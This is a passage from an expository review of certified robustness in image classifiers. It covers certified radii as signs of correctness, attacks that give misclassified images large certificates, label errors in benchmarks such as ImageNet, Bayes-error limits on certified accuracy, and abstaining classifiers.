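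More recent work has mostly estimated the distance to the decision boundary instead of certifying it, because estimates take much less computation. Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, searched for the smallest change that flipped a prediction and treated its size as a measure of confidence. Researchers compare such measures using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 100% means perfect separation, and 50% is no better than chance.

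| Training | Median distance, correct | Median distance, wrong | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00089 | 0.00017 | 82.9 |
| Adversarial | 0.00334 | 0.00049 | 82.5 |

Adversarial training moved the boundary away from both correctly and wrongly classified inputs. A typical mistake by the second network is about three times as far from the boundary as one by the first, but distance separates mistakes from correct predictions no better in the second network than in the first. A given radius is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which radii that network usually produces. On a different architecture in the same paper, however, adversarial training improved the separation, raising the AUC from 92.6 to 95.5.

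Yan and Weng then trained networks to move the boundary towards misclassified training images and away from correctly classified ones. On CIFAR-10, the distance to the boundary detected mistakes better than the softmax probability, the ordinary measure of confidence, which a network calculates from its scores with very little computation. The AUC was 95.9 for the distance and 93.7 for the softmax probability. On ImageNet, the softmax probability did better, with an AUC of 86.8 compared with 84.7 for the distance.

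The traffic-sign experiments lack this comparison. Franco and colleagues showed that filtering by certificate removes mistakes, but not that it removes more than a simple confidence threshold would. Certificates have other uses, since they prove something about attacks that softmax probabilities do not. But the ImageNet result suggests that they will sometimes indicate correctness less well than measures that take much less computation.

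A separate line of work scores each prediction by how much uncertainty the model could tolerate before its prediction changed. *Robustness quantification* (2025) introduced the approach, and *Robustness and uncertainty* (2025) reports that it assessed reliability better than uncertainty measures did on artificial data when training data were scarce or the test data had shifted. In *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) found that the two kinds of score were competitive with each other and worked better in combination. These results suggest that stability and uncertainty contain partly different information about whether a prediction is right, but they do not carry over directly to certified radii because the robustness scores do not measure a distance between inputs.

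### Blurred, rotated and rescaled signs

How well the certified radius separates correct predictions from wrong ones also depends on how closely the test images resemble the training images. Franco and colleagues repeated their pixel-change experiment on traffic signs they had blurred, rotated by up to 30 degrees, or rescaled by a random factor between 0.1 and 1. The first number in each cell below is the AUC for this separation, and the second is the network's accuracy in percent.

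| Network | Original signs | Blurred | Rotated | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, adversarial training | 87.7 / 90.8 | 82.4 / 85.7 | 77.2 / 71.9 | 54.4 / 38.6 |
| Convolutional, ordinary training | 85.7 / 92.7 | 79.7 / 91.7 | 69.0 / 63.8 | 50.9 / 38.6 |
| Fully connected, 6 layers | 75.8 / 85.4 | 69.3 / 80.2 | 66.5 / 59.7 | 49.6 / 24.9 |
| Fully connected, 4 layers | 81.4 / 84.8 | 66.9 / 77.9 | 70.4 / 59.0 | 53.1 / 27.4 |

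For the best network, the AUC falls from 87.7 on the original signs to 54.4 on the rescaled ones. The network also makes more mistakes on the rescaled signs, misclassifying about 61% of them, and the size of the certified radius gives almost no indication of which ones it gets wrong.

Franco and colleagues conclude that accuracy and certified robustness are strongly related. This is broadly true within each row of the table, because the harder images lower both numbers, but it is less clear between networks. On the original signs, the six-layer network is slightly more accurate than the four-layer one but has a lower AUC, and the ordinary convolutional network is more accurate than the adversarially trained one but has a lower AUC. Similarly, in Le and Cao's digit experiments, nearly equal accuracy went with very different numbers of certificates.

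Blurring the signs lowers the ordinary convolutional network's accuracy by only one percentage point but lowers its AUC by six points. Someone who monitored only accuracy would not notice that the certificates had become less informative.

### Why distant inputs get large certificates

Franco and colleagues also prove a theorem about inputs far from the training data. Roughly, multiplying all the values of almost any input by a large enough number produces an input for which a ReLU network's prediction is certifiably robust.

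The linear score from the first section, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, already behaves this way. The certified radius was the score's absolute value divided by 5.

| Input | Score | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 8 | 1.6 |
| (30, 10) | 125 | 25 |
| (300, 100) | 1,295 | 259 |

The radius is larger at (300, 100) than at (3, 1) because (300, 100) is farther from the boundary, but nothing in the calculation makes class A a better answer there.

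A ReLU network has many linear pieces instead of one, but the proof shows that a straight ray from the origin eventually stays in a single piece. Each pattern of on and off units corresponds to a convex region in which the network is linear. Because the regions are convex, the ray crosses each one at most once, and because there are finitely many, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves. Franco and colleagues take this step from earlier work by Hein and colleagues, who used it to show that ReLU networks remain highly confident far from their training data.

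In that last region, the score of class k at an input z is vₖ·z + aₖ, where vₖ is a list of weights and aₖ is a constant. Take z = αx, a copy of x scaled up by α, and let k be the class with the largest value of vₖ·x. Its lead over another class t is

α(vₖ − vₜ)·x + (aₖ − aₜ).

The first term grows in proportion to α and the second stays fixed, so class k's lead over every other class eventually exceeds any given amount. Because the weights no longer change, a change of limited size can reduce the lead only by a limited amount. Once the lead exceeds that amount, the prediction is the same throughout the ball. This is also easy to verify, since no unit switches on or off inside the ball.

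The theorem has three conditions. First, no two classes may have identical weights in the region, because the lead of one over the other would then stay at aₖ − aₜ however large α became. Second, the input must not lie in a direction where two classes tie for the largest value of v·x, which is why the theorem covers "almost any input" rather than every input. Third, the whole set of changed inputs must lie within a single linear region. This condition is easy to meet for a ball of fixed size, because the region widens along the ray in almost every direction. It is harder to meet for rotations, because the set of rotated versions grows with the input.

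Franco and colleagues confirmed the growth by scaling a single input by factors of up to 10,000, and the certified radius rose in proportion. They also note that this result is limited for images because pixel values must lie between 0 and 1. An image whose brightest pixel is 0.8, for example, can be scaled by at most 1.25. Although the theorem does not show that real photographs receive such certificates, it does show that a large certificate cannot, in general, mean that an input is familiar or that any class is right for it.

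### Photographs that are not traffic signs

Franco and colleagues trained a larger network, with 6,756 neurons, on all 43 classes of traffic signs. They then tested it on everyday objects and animals from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on house numbers photographed from the street. None of the 43 classes is correct for these images, so every prediction is wrong even before the image is perturbed.

They trained four versions of this network. One used outlier exposure, which adds unrelated images during training so that the network learns to respond to them with low confidence. Two used different kinds of adversarial training, and the fourth was trained with random noise. The AUC in the table is the probability, in percent, that a randomly chosen traffic sign gets a higher value than a randomly chosen unrelated image, so an AUC below 50 means the unrelated images usually get the higher values.

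| Unrelated images | Certified radius, outlier exposure | Softmax probability, outlier exposure | Certified radius, other three networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 18.9 | 97.9 | 55.4 to 60.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.1 | 97.9 | 58.2 to 62.7 |
| House numbers | 34.2 | 97.7 | 70.3 to 72.0 |

For the network with outlier exposure, the verifier certified more unrelated images than traffic signs. At a radius small enough to certify 95% of the traffic signs, it would also have certified 99.3% of the CIFAR-10 images. Yet the same network's softmax probability separated the two groups almost perfectly.

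A likely reason is that the certified radius depends on the top class's lead divided by how steeply the scores change. Outlier exposure trains the network to give unrelated images nearly equal scores, so the lead is small and the softmax probability is low. But if the scores are also nearly flat around such an image, the top class can stay the same even when the image changes a lot. Franco and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that gradients are more stable for the unrelated images, but did not test it.

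The paper presents this experiment as empirical confirmation of its theorem, but that claim is too strong. The CIFAR-10 images have the same range of pixel values as the traffic signs, so they are not far from the origin in the sense the theorem requires. The experiment is still evidence that a network can be more stable on images unrelated to its task.

The result also holds only for certain networks. With the other three, traffic signs usually had the larger radii, though the difference was often small. The certified radius of an ordinary convolutional network separated handwritten digits from letters with an AUC of 81.9, slightly better than the 79.3 of its softmax probability. On pictures of clothing, the radius did worse than the softmax probability (78.3 compared with 85.7).

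Franco and colleagues recommend combining certificates with a separate detector for unfamiliar images. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) instead builds the detector into the certified classifier by letting a smoothed classifier return "uncertain". The paper tests a CIFAR-10 classifier on photographs of telephones and keyboards, which belong to none of its classes. The smoothed classifier kept some of the base network's ability to recognise such images as unfamiliar.

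### Deliberately altered images

Nobody had chosen these images to mislead the verifier. Liu and colleagues considered an attacker who knows that a system rejects inputs with a small certified radius and therefore looks for misclassified inputs with a large one. They believed such inputs would be hard to find if the network was accurate.

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) found many misclassified inputs that received certificates. They produced these inputs by altering images in ways that still looked natural to people. The table gives the average certified radii under randomized smoothing.

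| Images | Noise level | Originals | Altered and misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong predictions had larger certified radii on average than the predictions for the original images. Ghiasi and colleagues describe this as the general result, but their ImageNet figures show the opposite at the two higher noise levels. Those figures may understate how large the radii of wrong predictions can be, because the team tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes to save computation.

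Ghiasi and colleagues also found this problem in networks trained for bound propagation, which they tested on CIFAR-10 with a permitted change of 8/255 per pixel. For the larger networks, an average of 28.8% of the original images had a certificate and a correct prediction, while 32.7% of the altered images had a certificate and a wrong prediction. An attacker can push the ratio in the earlier formula below 1, so that a certificate is no longer evidence that a prediction is correct.

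Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, obtained similar results on ImageNet with smaller alterations. In one example, the certified radius rose from 0.40 for the original image to 1.23 for the altered one, which received a wrong label. In another, it rose from 0.58 to 1.23. They selected these examples as illustrations, but the altered images' average radius also matched or exceeded that of the originals in most settings against a single smoothed network. A combination of three networks was more resistant to the attack, and at the highest noise level, altered images that fooled it had smaller radii than the originals.

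All these certificates are valid. In the first example from Vo and colleagues, the original and altered images are a Euclidean distance of 4 apart, far more than the certified radius of 1.23. The original therefore lies outside the certified region, so the usual argument for accepting certified predictions does not apply. People may still see no important difference between the two images, because Euclidean distance is a poor guide to what they notice.

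Ghiasi et al. and Vo et al. both say that they have not refuted any certificate, but they warn against treating a certificate as a sign that the label is right. Their experiments support that warning for systems that someone has a reason to attack. They do not undermine the earlier figures for ordinary images, where certified predictions were more likely to be correct.

### Certificates that refer to the true label

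Another approach is to change the definition of a certificate so that it cannot cover a mistake unnoticed. One example comes from work on patch attacks, in which an attacker replaces everything inside a small square of the image. Here the system returns a class and can also raise a warning, and a certificate for an image proves that certain patched versions of it will trigger the warning.

Methods differ in which patched images they guarantee a warning for. Some guarantee a warning whenever a patch changes the network's prediction. If the network already mistakes a cliff warning sign for one that lifts the speed limit, and makes the same mistake on a patched version, this guarantee does not apply. Other methods guarantee a warning whenever the prediction for the patched image differs from the true label. The first convention follows the prediction-change definition of an adversarial example,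 and the second follows the corrupted-instance definition.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) write in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* that earlier work overlooked certifying misclassified images. Some methods make many copies of an image, each with a mask over a different part, and certify the image only if the network gives every copy the true label. Few misclassified images pass this test. Zhou and colleagues also accept masked copies with a wrong label if the network has low confidence in that label, and they prove that the warning system still catches every harmful patched version.

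Under this definition, a certificate for a misclassified image is useful because it guarantees that the system will warn about the error. The guarantee covers the unpatched image because a patch may leave the pixels unchanged, which makes the image one of its own patched versions. On ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the image, Zhou and colleagues reduced the gap between ordinary accuracy and certified accuracy from 9.1 percentage points to 0.1.

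The improvement depends on the true label, which an ordinary robustness certificate does not use. The certification test compares the prediction for each masked copy with that label, so it can run only on labelled images before deployment, and it relies on the dataset's labels being correct. The warning system needs no labels and can run on new images.

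## Wrong and ambiguous reference labels

The experiments in the previous section counted a prediction as wrong if it disagreed with the dataset's label, but some of those labels are wrong. A network that repeats a wrong label throughout a certified region is therefore counted as certified and correct, while one that gives the right answer there is counted as making a certified mistake. Correcting the dataset would not solve the problem for other images, which have no single right label.

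### How far wrong labels can move certified accuracy

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, and for 600 of them the prediction has a certificate and matches the reference label. The certified accuracy is 60%. Now suppose 30 of the 1,000 labels are wrong.

At worst, all 30 mislabeled images are among the 600, so the network has repeated 30 wrong labels and only 570 of its certified predictions are correct. At best, all 30 are among the other 400 and the network gives each its true label with a certificate, so 630 certified predictions are correct. The true figure is therefore between 57% and 63%.

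In general, the true certified accuracy differs from the reported one by at most the share of wrong labels. A wrong label on an image without a certificate does not affect certified accuracy.

### How auditors found the errors

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used test sets. For each image, a network that had not trained on that image's label gave a probability for every class. An algorithm used these probabilities to estimate how many labels were wrong, then flagged that many images, starting with those where another class had a much higher probability than the dataset's label.

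Five crowd workers looked at each flagged image and chose the dataset's label, the algorithm's suggestion, both or neither. The dataset's label counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose it.

| Test set | Images | Flagged | Confirmed as errors | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
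| ImageNet | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |

The human check matters because only a fifth of the flagged CIFAR-10 labels were errors. *Wake Vision* (2024) used the same algorithm on another image dataset, where 12 to 16% of the flagged labels were errors.

These rates are probably too low, since nobody checked the images that the algorithm did not flag. Northcutt and colleagues therefore asked experts to review 1,934 ImageNet images, about half of them unflagged. The experts spent 67 seconds on each image, compared with the crowd workers' 5, and found a problem with 16% of the unflagged labels. This led to an estimate that nearly 20% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. However, in more than half of the unflagged images with a problem, the dataset's label and the suggested label both applied. Without such cases, the same figures give an error rate of about 9%.

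### ImageNet, labelled again

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They trained seven annotators, gave them related classes in groups, and showed them suggestions from AI models. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. Another, labelled as a Saharan horned viper, shows a sidewinder, a similar-looking snake. The team confirmed this by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

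| Result of the new annotation | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original label right, no other class valid | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Original label right, other classes also valid | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Original label wrong, one other class valid | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Original label wrong, several other classes valid | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No ImageNet class valid | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last three rows add up to about 12% wrong labels, but the rate depends on which images are included. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) gives 8.09% for a subset of 30,908 images from the same annotation. Errors also cluster in certain classes. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes an earlier audit of 13,450 ImageNet images, mostly of wild animals. The audit, in which ecologists took part, found that 12% of the labels were wrong overall, but more than 90%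 were wrong in some classes.

The new labels are not perfect either. The annotators were not wildlife experts, and the models' suggestions may have influenced them. On a set of difficult images where the model GPT-4o gave a different answer from theirs, the annotators accepted its answer about half the time.

### What this does to certified accuracy

On CIFAR-10, a label error rate of 0.54% could change the best certified accuracy in the first section's table, 81.7%, by only about half a percentage point.

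For ImageNet, the corresponding figure was 41.2%. If all the wrong labels had inflated it, the true figure would be about 29%. If they had all caused correct certified predictions to be counted as wrong, it would be about 49.5%. The upward shift is smaller because no prediction can be right for the 3.8% of images without a valid class. The upper figure also leaves out images where the network chose a second valid class.

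Both extremes are unlikely. EVA-02, the most accurate model that Volkov and colleagues tested, gave a valid label for about 1,400 of the 4,150 images that showed an ImageNet class but were originally mislabelled. Their figures imply that it repeated the wrong label on at least 1,370 others. The two effects almost cancelled out, so its accuracy rose by only 0.05 percentage points under the new labels. These predictions were not certified, and the balance could be different for certified ones.

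A network can learn to repeat wrong labels because many labelling errors are systematic. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet models on the images whose labels the crowd workers had corrected. NASNet, a large network, ranked first under the original labels and 29th under the corrected ones. The much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. On the full test set, correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking.

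Wrong labels also make the previous section's error counts less certain. At a radius of 0.75, the ResNet-50 had a certified prediction that disagreed with the label on about 4.4% of ImageNet images. This is less than the 8.3% of images that have a wrong label and at least one valid class, so label errors could explain all of these apparent mistakes, though they more likely explain only some.

### Traffic signs and street scenes

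The evidence on label quality for the German traffic signs is indirect. In *Man vs. Computer*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) asked 32 people to classify the 12,630 test images. On average, people agreed with the reference label 98.84% of the time overall and 97.63% for speed limits. The remaining 1.16% includes human mistakes and unreadable images as well as any wrong labels. Wrong labels are therefore probably rare, unless the participants made the same mistakes as the original labellers.

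Even a rate below 1% could matter in the traffic-sign experiments, because only about 1% of the images had a certificate for the wrong sign. A few dozen wrong labels or unreadable signs could make up much of that group.

Label errors seem somewhat more common in other street images. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that 3 of 200 sampled labels were certainly wrong in Cityscapes, a set of urban driving scenes, and 6 of 200 in COCO, a set of everyday scenes. These samples are too small to give precise rates.

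### Training on a wrong label

A wrong label in the training data can affect the network itself. Ordinary training penalises the network if its prediction at x differs from the label y. Certified training instead penalises the worst result anywhere in the ball around x, using the same y throughout:

minimise the average over (x, y) of: max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r of loss(f(x′), y).

If y is wrong, the network learns to give the wrong answer throughout the ball. Suppose a training input at −0.5 on the earlier number line is labelled B, although the true label below 0 is A. With a radius of 0.1, training pushes the network towards B everywhere from −0.6 to −0.4. If training succeeds, the verifier can issue a valid certificate for the wrong class.

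Correctly labelled neighbours can counteract this. If many training inputs near −0.5 have the label A, their balls overlap with the mislabelled input's ball, and training on them favours A in the overlap. But images that differ by only a few brightness levels per pixel are rare in a training set, so a mislabelled image will often have no such neighbours.

*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) proves that a related problem occurs even when every original label is right. Changing an image can change how likely each class is, but adversarial training keeps the original label. The labels of the changed images are therefore noisy, and the amount of noise is at least the mismatch between the true and assigned label distributions. This result supports the mechanism but does not measure how far one wrong label spreads in a trained network.

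### Errors and ambiguity

A wrong label can be corrected, but an ambiguous input does not contain enough information to determine the correct label. *Ambiguous Annotations* (2024), which deals with pedestrians in street scenes, defines ambiguous cases as those where annotators disagree because they cannot objectively observe the true label. Even experts who make no mistakes can disagree about such cases.

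Audits often mix wrong labels with ambiguous ones. Northcutt and colleagues confirmed 54 label errors in CIFAR-10, but most workers agreed on a replacement label for only 18 of them. For 32 others, no answer had a majority. Another project collected many human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, and *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) picked out 886 images where people disagreed most. Ambiguity seems to be far more common than clear error on CIFAR-10.

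*Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) counts wrong and ambiguous labels separately in a dataset of dirty camera lenses. 685 images had a clear annotation error, and another 519 were ambiguous, mostly because the line between "transparent" and "semi-transparent" dirt is unclear.

Cropping an image can also create ambiguity. Stallkamp and colleagues took their reference labels from the full camera images, while the people in their experiment saw only the cropped signs, as a classifier does. Most of the best participant's mistakes were on speed limit signs, where low resolution made the digits hard to read. This participant made no mistakes on images larger than 45 pixels.

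Some datasets set ambiguous inputs aside. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (Ertler, Mislej and colleagues, 2019) describes a collection of street images from around the world. Annotators marked 85,122 of its 257,543 signs (33%) as impossible to classify, usually because they were too small, blurred or hidden. A test on the remaining signs does not measure how a network handles these, although a car's camera will record many like them.

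The equivalence proved earlier assumes exactly one true label at every point, so it does not apply to such inputs. Two possible responses are to accept any label from a permitted set or to treat the label as probabilistic.

### Bayes error

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on a task. If p(k | x) is the probability that an input x has the label k, the best classifier always picks the most likely label, and its error rate is

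β = average over x of (1 − maxₖ p(k | x)).

Suppose a blurred speed-limit sign could be a 30 or an 80, and 70% of the signs that look like this are 30s. The best answer is "30", which is wrong for 30% of these signs even if the network has a certificate for that answer around the blurred image. If 10% of all images are like this and the rest are clear, the Bayes error is 3%.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, derive a limit on certified accuracy from this idea. They first observe that robust training gives each input's label to all its neighbours. Doing this for every input blurs each class's distribution by averaging it over a ball of radius r.

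They prove that blurring cannot reduce the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier, because the highest of several averages is never more than the average of the highest values. On one artificial dataset, blurring raised the Bayes error from 5.39% to 9.66%.

They then find where the most likely class changes in the blurred distributions. They count every input within r of such a boundary as a failure. For other inputs, they add the probability that the most likely class is wrong. They subtract the total from 100% to get the limit.

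Suppose inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1 on the number line, with the true boundary at 0 and a radius of 0.1. No input is ambiguous, so the Bayes error is zero. But 10% of the inputs lie within 0.1 of the boundary, which limits certified accuracy to 90%. The limit holds because any useful classifier must switch labels somewhere, and moving that point away from 0 does not help.

For CIFAR-10, with a maximum change of 2/255 per pixel, Zhang and Sun estimate a Bayes error of 5.24% and a limit of 67.49%. Most of the gap between that limit and 100% therefore comes from the demand for stability, not from ambiguity in the original images. They report that the best certified accuracy rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. (The 81.7% quoted earlier is for a Euclidean radius, so it does not contradict the limit.)

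They also calculate a stricter limit that requires a correct prediction at every neighbour. This limit is about 63% for CIFAR-10, and their network reached 54.26%. On an artificial dataset of two overlapping moon-shaped clouds, the network's score fell from 84.24% under the usual measure to almost zero under the strict one. The clouds overlap slightly everywhere, so a large enough sample will include a point with the other label near almost any input. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) extends the analysis to a weaker requirement, robustness that holds only with a given probability, and finds that Bayes error limits this too.

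### How firm the limit is

The 67.49% figure depends on an estimate of how each class is distributed among all possible images, because the true distribution is unknown. Zhang and Sun estimated it by fitting smooth distributions to the available images. They also prove that the Bayes error is zero if no input ever appears with two different labels, so a dataset with one label per distinct image is not enough to detect ambiguity.

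One of the paper's results suggests that its Bayes error estimates are inaccurate. A Bayes error of 5.24% on CIFAR-10 would limit accuracy to 94.76%, but the paper's ordinary network reached 97.9%. The network may have exceeded this limit because the test set records only one label for an ambiguous image, and a network can learn which label the labellers tend to choose.

Another problem is that the derivation scores classifiers on the blurred distributions instead of the original ones. Suppose class A is spread evenly from −1.25 to −0.25 and class B from 0.25 to 1.25, with a radius of 0.24. A classifier that switches at 0 is correct and certified at every input, so its certified accuracy is 100%. But the formula gives a limit of about 95%, because blurring moves part of each class into the gap between them.

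Zhang and Sun acknowledge research suggesting that the classes in real image datasets are well separated, as in this example. They reply that taking and compressing photographs always loses some information, so some Bayes error is inevitable. That is a good reason to expect certified accuracy to stay below 100%, but it does not prove that certified accuracy cannot exceed 67.49%.

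## Certified regions that cross a true class boundary

Suppose every input has exactly one true label, the dataset records it correctly, and the network predicts it at the centre of a certified region. The network can still be wrong elsewhere in the region, because the true label may change there. Changing a few pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, and a certificate that covers both images guarantees that the network classifies both as a 3.

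### A certificate and correctness exclude each other

Let B be a region that contains two points u and v with different true labels. Then:

- A network with a valid certificate for B is wrong somewhere in B.
- A network that is correct everywhere in B has no valid certificate for B.

The first statement follows from the equivalence proved earlier. The second is its contrapositive, since a network that is correct at both u and v gives them different answers. The first means that a certificate is not always a good sign, and the second that a missing certificate is not always a defect.

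The result also limits a certified network's accuracy within B, because the network gives one answer throughout B and is right only where that answer is the true label. On the earlier number line, the flawed network was wrong on 36% of the region from −0.45 to 0.25. No network certified on that region can do better, because neither class fills more than 64% of it.

The stricter measure that Zhang and Sun used requires the prediction to be constant and correct throughout the region. No classifier can meet this requirement at an input close to a true class boundary.

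### No useful classifier is robust everywhere

A network cannot avoid this problem by being robust at every input. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* that only a network that gives the same answer to every input can be robust at all of them.

A version of the proof needs only repeated halving. If a classifier puts two inputs a and b in different classes, its prediction at the midpoint of the straight line between them must differ from its prediction at a or at b. At least one half of the line therefore has different predictions at its two ends. Halving that piece, and each time keeping a half whose ends have different predictions, gives pieces that shrink towards a single point z. Every ball around z, however small, contains two different predictions, so no certificate with a positive radius exists for z.

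Izza and Marques-Silva illustrate this with a linear classifier trained on five numbers. The numbers 0, 0.3 and 0.4 belong to class 0, while 0.7 and 1 belong to class 1. The classifier labels all five correctly and switches from class 0 to class 1 at about 0.6946. Someone who tested only the training points would find it robust to changes of up to 0.0054, the gap between 0.7 and the switch, but at 0.6946 itself an arbitrarily small change can alter the predicted class.

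Digital images have discrete brightness levels, so the halving eventually has to stop, but a similar argument applies. We can turn one image into another in steps that each change one pixel by one level. If the network classifies the two images differently, its prediction must change at one of these steps. The image just before that change has no certificate for a radius of one brightness level or more.

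The proof covers every non-constant classifier, including a perfect one.

Izza and Marques-Silva draw much stronger conclusions. They call efforts to certify robustness "necessarily futile" and write that any classifier declared locally robust is guaranteed not to be. This doesn't follow, because a certificate for one image applies only to the ball around that image, and a fragile input elsewhere does not refute it. Their argument does show that certificates on a sample of test images don't establish that a network is robust in general. They criticise the field's annual verification competition on these grounds because it takes its inputs at random from existing datasets.

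Their definition of certified robustness, quoted from earlier work, requires a guarantee for any input that the prediction is constant "within some set" around it. If the size of the set may vary between inputs, the earlier linear score almost satisfies this, because its certified radius is positive at every input except those exactly on the decision boundary, where it is zero.

The proof also assumes that every input along the line could occur. In the earlier example of two classes with a gap between them, a classifier that switched classes inside the gap was robust at every real input. Izza and Marques-Silva reply that an estimated distribution of inputs may be wrong, and that an unlikely input can still occur. Their reply is fair when someone claims an absolute guarantee, but less so when the claim is about typical inputs.

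### Refusing to answer near the boundary

A classifier can also create its own gap between classes by declining to answer. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds an "abstain" output to the classes. It defines a classifier as globally robust at radius ε if any two inputs within ε of each other receive the same class, or at least one of them receives "abstain".

In their networks, abstaining has a score of its own. Let j be the class with the highest score, and let Kᵢ be a limit on how fast the score of class i can change per unit of distance. The score for abstaining is

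the largest value, over all other classes i, of: (score of i) + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)·ε.

The score for abstaining is the highest score a rival could reach, relative to class j, if every score moved in the least favourable direction. Say class j has a score of 8, its only rival has 5, and each score can change by at most 1 per unit of distance. At ε = 1 the score for abstaining is 7, so the network answers j. At ε = 2 it is 9, so the network abstains. Whenever the network answers, its underlying prediction is robust at radius ε.

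Two answered inputs with different predicted classes must then lie more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, the balls around them would share a point, and the underlying network would have to give that point two different predictions.

Abstention removes the conflict for a network that has learned the true boundary. On the number line, a network that switches at 0 and abstains within 0.1 of it never gives a wrong answer or assigns different classes to inputs that are close together. But a network abstains near its own boundary, even if that boundary is wrong. The flawed network from earlier switches at 0.3, so with a radius of 0.1 it abstains from 0.2 to 0.4. It still answers A between 0 and 0.2, where the true label is B, and it withholds correct answers between 0.3 and 0.4. A radius of 0.3 would cover all its mistakes, but choosing that radius requires knowing how far the learned boundary is from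 the true one.

Abstaining everywhere also satisfies the definition, so the cost in lost answers matters. Leino and colleagues report these results for Euclidean distance:

| Test set | Radius | Correct without abstaining | Answered and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 99.0% | 95.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 1.58 | 97.0% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 77.0% | 58.4% |

At the larger radius, the digit classifier abstains on about a third of the inputs it would have classified correctly. Some of this loss comes from loose bounds on how fast the scores can change, but some loss is unavoidable. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that there is a trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness whichever algorithm chooses the inputs to abstain on.

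*Beyond Robustness* (2021) describes how to add an abstain option to any classifier, by letting it answer only in a part of the input space where an analysis has shown it to be stable. In *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020), the classifier instead gives an input the class of its nearest training example, and answers "don't know" if that example is too far away. This rule withholds answers on inputs unlike anything in the training data, which the rule of Leino and colleagues does not do. It still relies on the assumption that inputs close to a training example share its true label.

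### Altered digits inside a certified radius

Testing whether a trained network's certified regions cross true class boundaries requires true labels for altered inputs. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) asked people to label such inputs.

They start from a labelling oracle O, which gives each input its true label or assigns it to a "garbage class" if it has none. For handwritten digits, the oracle is a group of people looking at the image. For an input x with label y, the size of the smallest class-changing perturbation is

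ε*(x) = the smallest ‖Δ‖ for which O(x + Δ) is neither y nor garbage.

Any certified region with a radius of at least ε*(x) contains an image of another class. An image altered enough to change its true class but not the network's prediction is an "invariance adversarial example". The definition of an adversarial example in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* excludes such images, as does the one described earlier from *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*.

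Nobody can compute ε*(x) exactly, but if people read an altered image as a different digit, ε*(x) is at most the size of the alteration. Tramèr and colleagues produced such images with an algorithm. For each test digit, it searched for a close match among the training digits of other classes, including slightly rotated, shifted, sheared and resized copies. It then moved the brightness of each pixel towards that of the match by at most 0.3 or 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second version limited the number of changed pixels instead of the size of each change, and its successful images differed from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels on average. One team member also altered 50 random test digits by hand in a pixel editor, trying to change their class.

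Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a label that differed from the original.

| Permitted change | Altered by | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| Few pixels, any amount | Algorithm | 55% |
| 0.3 per pixel | Algorithm | 21% |
| 0.3 per pixel | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 per pixel | Algorithm | 37% |
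| 0.4 per pixel | Hand | 88% |

All the evaluators gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. The new labels are therefore due to the alterations, not to careless reading.

Tramèr and colleagues ran an existing digit classifier on the images altered by up to 0.4 per pixel. The classifier had a certified accuracy of 87% at that radius. On the algorithm's 100 images, its predictions matched the original label 96% of the time but the people's label only 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-made images, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the same as random guessing among ten digits.

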